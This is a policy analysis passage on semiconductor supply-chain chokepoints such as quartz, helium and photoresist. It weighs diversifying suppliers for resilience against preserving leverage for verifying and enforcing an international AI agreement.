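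A group of nuclear supplier countries has coordinated its export rules since India's first nuclear test in 1974, and in 1992 it added a list of items that also have ordinary uses. Investigators who track trade in such items can suspect a nuclear programme that doesn't exist or miss one that does. In 2001 Western agencies intercepted high-strength aluminium tubes on their way to Iraq. The tubes were for artillery rockets, but the CIA concluded that they were for enriching uranium. Two years later, American and British intelligence helped to stop a ship carrying enrichment parts to Libya. A workshop in Malaysia had made the parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Malaysia was outside the suppliers' group, so even complete export reports from the group's members would not have included them.

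The tubes show the risk of any scheme that relies on tracking materials that also have other uses. A false alarm about photoresist would be less dangerous than a mistaken case for war, but a few such alarms could destroy confidence in an agreement.

Drug control is the hardest test, because there are many violators and they can change their recipes. Under a 1988 United Nations convention, governments monitor the trade in precursor chemicals and can ask for advance notice of shipments, which lets officials check that a buyer is genuine before the goods leave. In 1995 American authorities shut down two companies that supplied more than half the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from about 90 per cent to 20 per cent. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity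 had nearly recovered within 18 months.

Fentanyl makers adapted differently. After the United Nations brought the two main precursors under control in 2017, producers switched to other chemicals from which they could make those two, and the UN added three more chemicals to the list in 2022. A fab is far less flexible because it is tied to its recipe, and it can't move quickly. Both differences favour chip inspectors, but a treaty would have to deal with governments, which can subsidise a poor substitute indefinitely and order their customs officers to ignore violations.

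### Where American quartz goes

Accounting for an input requires records that separate it from other materials. The United States lacks such records for high-purity quartz, one of the most discussed inputs. According to Goodin, it falls under two American trade codes that also cover other kinds of sand and quartz, so nobody can reliably estimate how much the country exports or imports. The customs records can't show how much Spruce Pine quartz goes to China, Norway or Japan.

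Production figures are also too coarse to reveal undeclared chip production. Goodin rounds them to the nearest 100,000 tonnes to protect the two companies' confidential data, and gives 200,000 tonnes for 2024 and 100,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure could represent anything from 50,000 to 150,000 tonnes. Chinese crucible makers reportedly bought nearly 40,000 tonnes a year, which is less than the possible rounding error. If one 60-kilogram crucible yields silicon for 1,000 wafers, the quartz for a million AI dies weighs about 1.3 tonnes.

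Bring argues in *Silicon Security* that the American government should get better information before trying to use Spruce Pine as leverage against China. Officials lack clear information about where the quartz ends up, and the mining companies have established customers in Asia. Bring proposes asking the 484(f) Committee, which defines American trade codes, to create specific codes for high-purity quartz.

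New codes would be cheap and would allow a crude check, such as comparing a country's imports with the output of its crucible makers. But customs records usually give only the next destination. Quartz that leaves North Carolina for one country may be made into a crucible in another and used to melt silicon for wafers in a third. To trace it that far, officials would need sales records from the mining companies, the crucible makers and the wafer makers, and most of the crucible and wafer makers are outside American jurisdiction.

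## Policy analysis: the cost of keeping supply concentrated

When only two companies mine a material, officials can monitor or withhold it fairly easily, but one flood or one hostile government can cut off every customer. Second sources, reserves and domestic plants protect customers but weaken an embargo. In 2025 and 2026, governments mostly chose to protect customers, for reasons that had little to do with AI agreements. Better trade codes for quartz are one of the few policies that would help both treaty inspectors and wafer makers worried about their next delivery.

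### What governments and analysts want to build

AEI considers self-sufficiency unrealistic for the American chip industry. It recommends buying from more places, qualifying second sources in advance, holding reserves of minerals and investing in selected plants. Advance qualification is probably the cheapest of these measures and the most damaging to an embargo. A fab that loses its supplier of tungsten hexafluoride normally needs 18 to 24 months to approve another, so with three months of stock it would be short of the gas for 15 to 21 months. If it has already approved a second supplier, it only has to wait for a delivery, provided that supplier has gas to spare.

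Reserves cost little, but they are hard to arrange. Carl Jackson told ChinaTalk that fabs keep hardly any safety stock of materials. Some gases corrode the cylinders they are stored in, and a fab can store only about a month's supply of hydrofluoric acid. A country would have to keep most of its reserve outside the fabs, or store raw minerals, which last indefinitely but are useless without plants to purify them.

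American policy has mostly neglected those plants. The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises American fabs and has brought in new ones, but Jackson has seen no support in it for the chemical suppliers they depend on. In 2025 two members of Congress introduced the SEMI Investment Act to extend the law's tax credit to materials suppliers. The Compressed Gas Association, whose industry would benefit, welcomed the bill in *CGA Applauds Introduction of the SEMI Investment Act of 2025*. The Defense Department is also looking for partners to build a plant that would purify neon and helium to chip grade, according to NCMS's *Securing America's Rare Gas Supply Chain*.

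Such plants may need support long after they open. Jackson says fabs usually buy specialty gases on one-year contracts and choose between identical products on price. A second source that got orders only in emergencies would not survive long in that market.

China has funded every part of the chip supply chain at once. Taiwan's chip industry association asked in April 2026 for strategic reserves of helium and natural gas, according to IBS Electronics' *Taiwan Chip Industry Urges Helium and Natural Gas Stockpiles* (2026). Japan has moved towards more concentration in photoresist. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought JSR, one of the main producers, for about 900 billion yen, partly so that JSR could lead mergers among Japanese materials companies.

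The United States once had a large helium reserve, built up under a federal programme that Congress started in 1925 to secure supplies for defence. In 2013 Congress ordered the government to dispose of what remained. The industrial gas company Messer made the top bid in January 2024 (Bureau of Land Management, *BLM completes sale of Federal Helium System*) and took over the system that June. The sale raised $460 million (Bureau of Land Management, *BLM Helium System sale provides $460 million to U.S. Treasury*). Less than two years later, the war on Iran cut off Qatar's helium. When the Department of Energy listed the gas as critical, assistant secretary Audrey Robertson called it a possible "single point of failure" (McDermott and St. John, 2026, *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*).

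The storage site and its helium still existed after the sale, but the government had given up the ability to decide who would get that helium in a shortage. A state that wanted to supply only the fabs that kept an agreement would need that same ability.

### Pax Silica

The main attempt to coordinate such policies among allies is Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, says that economic security "requires reducing excessive dependencies" and also supports cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Adding suppliers would reduce dependencies but make the technologies harder to protect.

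The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers see Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* similarly describes the group's aim as a political and material perimeter around the chip industry. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* finds the group less interested in restricting access to advanced AI than the Biden administration was, and more interested in making deals.

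Pax Silica had grown to 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, by its June 2026 summit, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean considers it the best forum available but criticizes it for having nonbinding commitments and unfocused goals, leaving out Canada and Mexico, and producing few concrete results.

In November 2026, ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on technology security. The signatories include Japan, South Korea and Qatar but not the Netherlands, Germany or Taiwan (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The ten therefore produce photoresist, memory and helium, but they do not make EUV machines or the mirrors for them, and they do not host TSMC's main fabs.

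Little money has followed so far. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not find out how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be about 0.2 per cent of the $120 billion that Jackson says China has invested in its chip industry.

Pax Silica could become a place for countries to coordinate what they deny China, but it would be poorly suited to running an agreement with China. Its members want to depend less on Chinese materials, which are part of what China could withhold if the United States broke the agreement. If AEI's advice succeeds, China will have fewer ways to punish an American violation, and so perhaps less reason to sign.

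### When a second source only moves the risk

The clearest example is the switch from Qatari to American helium that Wang warned about. South Korea bought about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix have since reportedly signed long-term contracts with Linde and Air Products, which get much of their helium from the United States (Electricity and Control, 2026).

The United States produces even more helium than Qatar did. McDermott and St. John report that it made 81 million cubic metres in 2025, or 43 per cent of the world's supply, and exported 38 million. Qatar made about 63 million that year, so all of America's exports would replace only about 60 per cent of Qatar's output. American extraction plants are already running at their limits, and new ones take years to license and build. Until they open, most of the additional helium that Asian chipmakers buy from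 America would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

The change still made the fabs less vulnerable to a war in the Gulf. But it also gave Washington a new way to pressure Taiwan and South Korea, which make nearly all the world's advanced logic chips and most of its high-bandwidth memory. That might help the United States enforce an AI agreement's limits on production there, but it would make a limit on the United States itself even harder to enforce.

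Some second sources offer less protection than they seem to, because they depend on the same upstream supplier as the first. Jackson says most buyers at fabs don't know where the fluorine in their gases comes from, and that even the most careful companies may know only one or two steps back. Ten or twelve materials may trace back to a single mine. A fab might buy from both a Japanese firm and a Korean firm, but an export ban on Chinese fluorine compounds could stop both supplies.

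### How much leverage a second supplier removes

A simple model shows how differently extra suppliers affect accidents and embargoes. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of a long outage in any year, outages are independent, and any one supplier could serve the whole market. Suppose also that each supplier's government has an 80 per cent chance of joining an embargo.

| Suppliers | All have an outage in the same year | Embargo is complete, suppliers in different countries | Embargo is complete, suppliers in one country |
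|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 51% | 80% |
| 5 | Almost never | 33% | 80% |

Adding a second supplier removes 95 per cent of the accident risk and reduces the chance of a complete embargo by a fifth. Each further supplier reduces the accident risk only slightly but makes an embargo even less likely to hold. If all the suppliers are in one country, adding more doesn't weaken an embargo, because one government can still order all of them to stop.

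The model overstates the benefits of diversification in two ways. Outages aren't always independent; the 2011 earthquake closed a wafer plant and a resin plant in the same village. The surviving supplier also needs spare capacity, which somebody has to pay for in normal years. Still, the last column suggests that more plants under the same government can protect customers from fires and floods without weakening that government's control. They offer no protection if the government itself stops exports, which South Korea feared in 2019.

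Resilience policy weakens denial only if the new source would sell to the country under embargo. Coherent's new capacity for indium phosphide in Texas, for example, reduces China's power over American companies but doesn't help China get photoresist. Much of the capacity that Pax Silica's members want to build would not supply such a country either.

### For and against keeping chokepoints

The argument for keeping chokepoints depends on how long an agreement would need them. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, the slow end of the estimates that Barnett cites, a training run that needs 250,000 H100s now would need about

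250,000 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 1,000

in five years. Controlling the supply of chips might then matter much less, because hidden chips would be enough. If the useful period is that short, a government that pays for a rival resist plant today could lose its leverage halfway through. The loss would also be permanent, since a new supplier rarely disappears when a dispute ends, whereas outages do end. The interruptions of 2011, 2022, 2024 and 2026 caused no known general loss of chip output, so the cost of waiting a few more years before diversifying might be small.

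This reasoning is an inference from published estimates. Of the analysts discussed so far, Bring comes closest to it. Bring wants the United States to defend its advantage in quartz and wants quartz named a critical material, but is concerned with competition against China and does not discuss an AI agreement.

A government that follows this reasoning can choose not to build its own alternatives, but it can't stop a rival from building them. Chinese companies took only about 15 years to build up their gas industry, and Jackson expects China to close the remaining gap in helium too. Holding off on alternatives may therefore leave allied fabs dependent on a few plants long after the rival has found other suppliers.

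Concentrated supply is also costly when there is no embargo, and much of the cost falls on people who have nothing to do with AI. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) recounts how the memory industry shrank from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three, as repeated slumps bankrupted the others. The survivors are cautious about building new factories. When AI companies' demand for memory rose, some prices increased by more than 600 per cent in 2025, although nobody was withholding supply. Analysts expected 2026 sales to fall by 11 per cent for personal computers and 13 per cent for smartphones. An embargo that removed supply from the same market would add to these costs.

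A serious shortage can cost far more than preventing it. CNAS cites an estimate that carmakers lost $210 billion in 2021 because they lacked chips, many of which cost only a few dollars. If second sources raised the world's $5 billion annual bill for specialty gases and chemicals by a fifth, they would cost $1 billion a year. They would pay for themselves if they lowered the annual chance of a $210 billion loss by about 0.5 percentage points. The 2021 shortage arose mainly because carmakers cancelled orders and fabs gave the capacity to other customers, so it shows how large such a loss can be but not how often a shortage of materials would cause one.

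For most gases, the case against keeping supply concentrated seems clearly stronger. China can already make them, so keeping other countries dependent on a few plants would add risk without adding much enforcement power. The case for waiting to diversify is stronger for EUV photoresist, mask blanks and mirrors. China has a large state-backed programme to develop EUV lithography, including the optics, and funds domestic photoresist, but commercial production still seems many years away. The aims of preserving leverage and making supply resilient are easily mixed. CNAS, for example, argues that scarcity gives the United States more leverage over chips, and also wants Pax Silica to help allies build a more resilient supply.

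### Who would hold the power

Some critics object to strict controls on computing power because whoever enforced them would need the authority to deny anyone a resource that every modern economy uses. A government already becoming less democratic could use that authority to make its rule permanent, and some critics think the result could be worse than the danger the controls were meant to prevent.

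These critics also reject the comparison with uranium. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the reactors and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are useful for almost anything, so separating dangerous work from harmless work may require looking at what people do with them. The critics know of no technique that could do this without a large loss of privacy.

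Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines partly addresses this concern. If only chip factories, large buyers and data centres have to register, most people will never deal with an inspector. Controls on inputs intrude even less, since they cover only the supplies going into the factory. But withholding resist threatens a fab's harmless products as well as its dangerous ones. Sastry and colleagues, who also discuss the danger of concentrated power, recommend exempting ordinary chips and small amounts of AI computing from any controls, which isn't possible with an embargo on a general-purpose material.

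A second reply is that this power acts slowly. Cutting off quartz would take about a year to stop production of new accelerators, which would give other countries time to respond, and it would not disable chips already installed. It is therefore a poor tool for seizing power suddenly, but it could still be an effective threat, as China showed with rare earths in 2025.

Supporters of an agreement can also point out that this power already exists. The United States, China and Japan have all used chip inputs in disputes, with no neutral body to judge whether they were right. An agreement could require an independent finding and the consent of several governments before anyone withheld supplies. Requiring several governments to consent would make enforcement less reliable, however. Under the model above, if three governments had to agree and each had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, they would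 act together only about half the time, even against a real violation.

This is a good answer to the fear that an agreement would create a new power over supply. It is less convincing if members also agree not to develop competitors, because that would help the existing holders keep their power. The objection is therefore strongest against deliberate efforts to preserve chokepoints and much weaker against monitoring.

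### Whether the conflict can be softened

A shared register would let governments add suppliers without losing track of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues have proposed one for critical components, including gases and resists. Ten suppliers can be as easy to account for as one if all ten report, but if two that sell a fifth of the material don't report, the register can't fully account for any buyer's supply. A register could also make supply more resilient by showing fabs which of their suppliers depend on the same mine. Using it for both purposes is an inference from Jackson's account, not part of the proposal.

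The closest scheme that a government has started is the Silicon Highway, a cargo-verification system that the State Department plans to begin in Panama with up to $50 million. It would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically, and speed up the processing of trusted ones. Bean thinks such tracking could help enforce export controls on minerals and AI chips. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the contract.

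The system would record goods that pass through participating ports, so it would miss a Chinese fab's purchases from Chinese suppliers. It would also give its operators influence over which companies counted as trusted. Bureaucracy Times raises unanswered questions about who could see the data and how a company could correct a mistake.

A treaty register would need a legal duty to report, which few current policies on materials include. Liu and Turobov distinguish policies that monitor an activity, for example by listing it, from policies that require companies to disclose information. The American helium listing doesn't require fabs to report their use.

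**Reserves under joint control** have a precedent in nuclear policy. The IAEA keeps low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that a member can buy if its normal supply fails for reasons other than a technical or commercial dispute. The buyer must have an inspection agreement in force and no unresolved finding that it diverted material. Countries that follow the rules therefore have less need for their own enrichment plants.

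Applying this to chip materials is an inference, but an international body could hold a reserve of quartz, tungsten or blank wafers and release them to any fab that admitted inspectors. The reserve would help protect members from shortages caused by accidents or trade disputes, and a violator would lose access to both its suppliers and the reserve. A reserve would work badly for helium, which is costly to store, and for photoresist, which spoils. The host country could also seize the stock, so the body would probably have to divide it among several countries.

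Monitoring a few steps closely while diversifying everything else would avoid much of the conflict. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring logic, memory, packaging and EUV machines. Combining this with deliberate diversification of gases and minerals is another inference, but the two are compatible because those bulk materials are poor evidence of AI chip production. More helium plants would give hospitals and fabs a more secure supply, and inspectors would lose almost no useful evidence.

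Even the monitored steps can be made less vulnerable to disruption without adding companies. TSMC is already making 4-nanometre chips at its first Arizona fab and plans five more fabs there, according to CNAS. These fabs would reduce the effect of an earthquake in Taiwan on supply, and inspectors would still deal with one company, though at more sites. Japanese resist makers could similarly open plants in other countries that had promised to join an embargo on a violator. However, their customers may want a supplier that no such coalition could shut down, and a plant that met this demand could also supply a country that broke the agreement.
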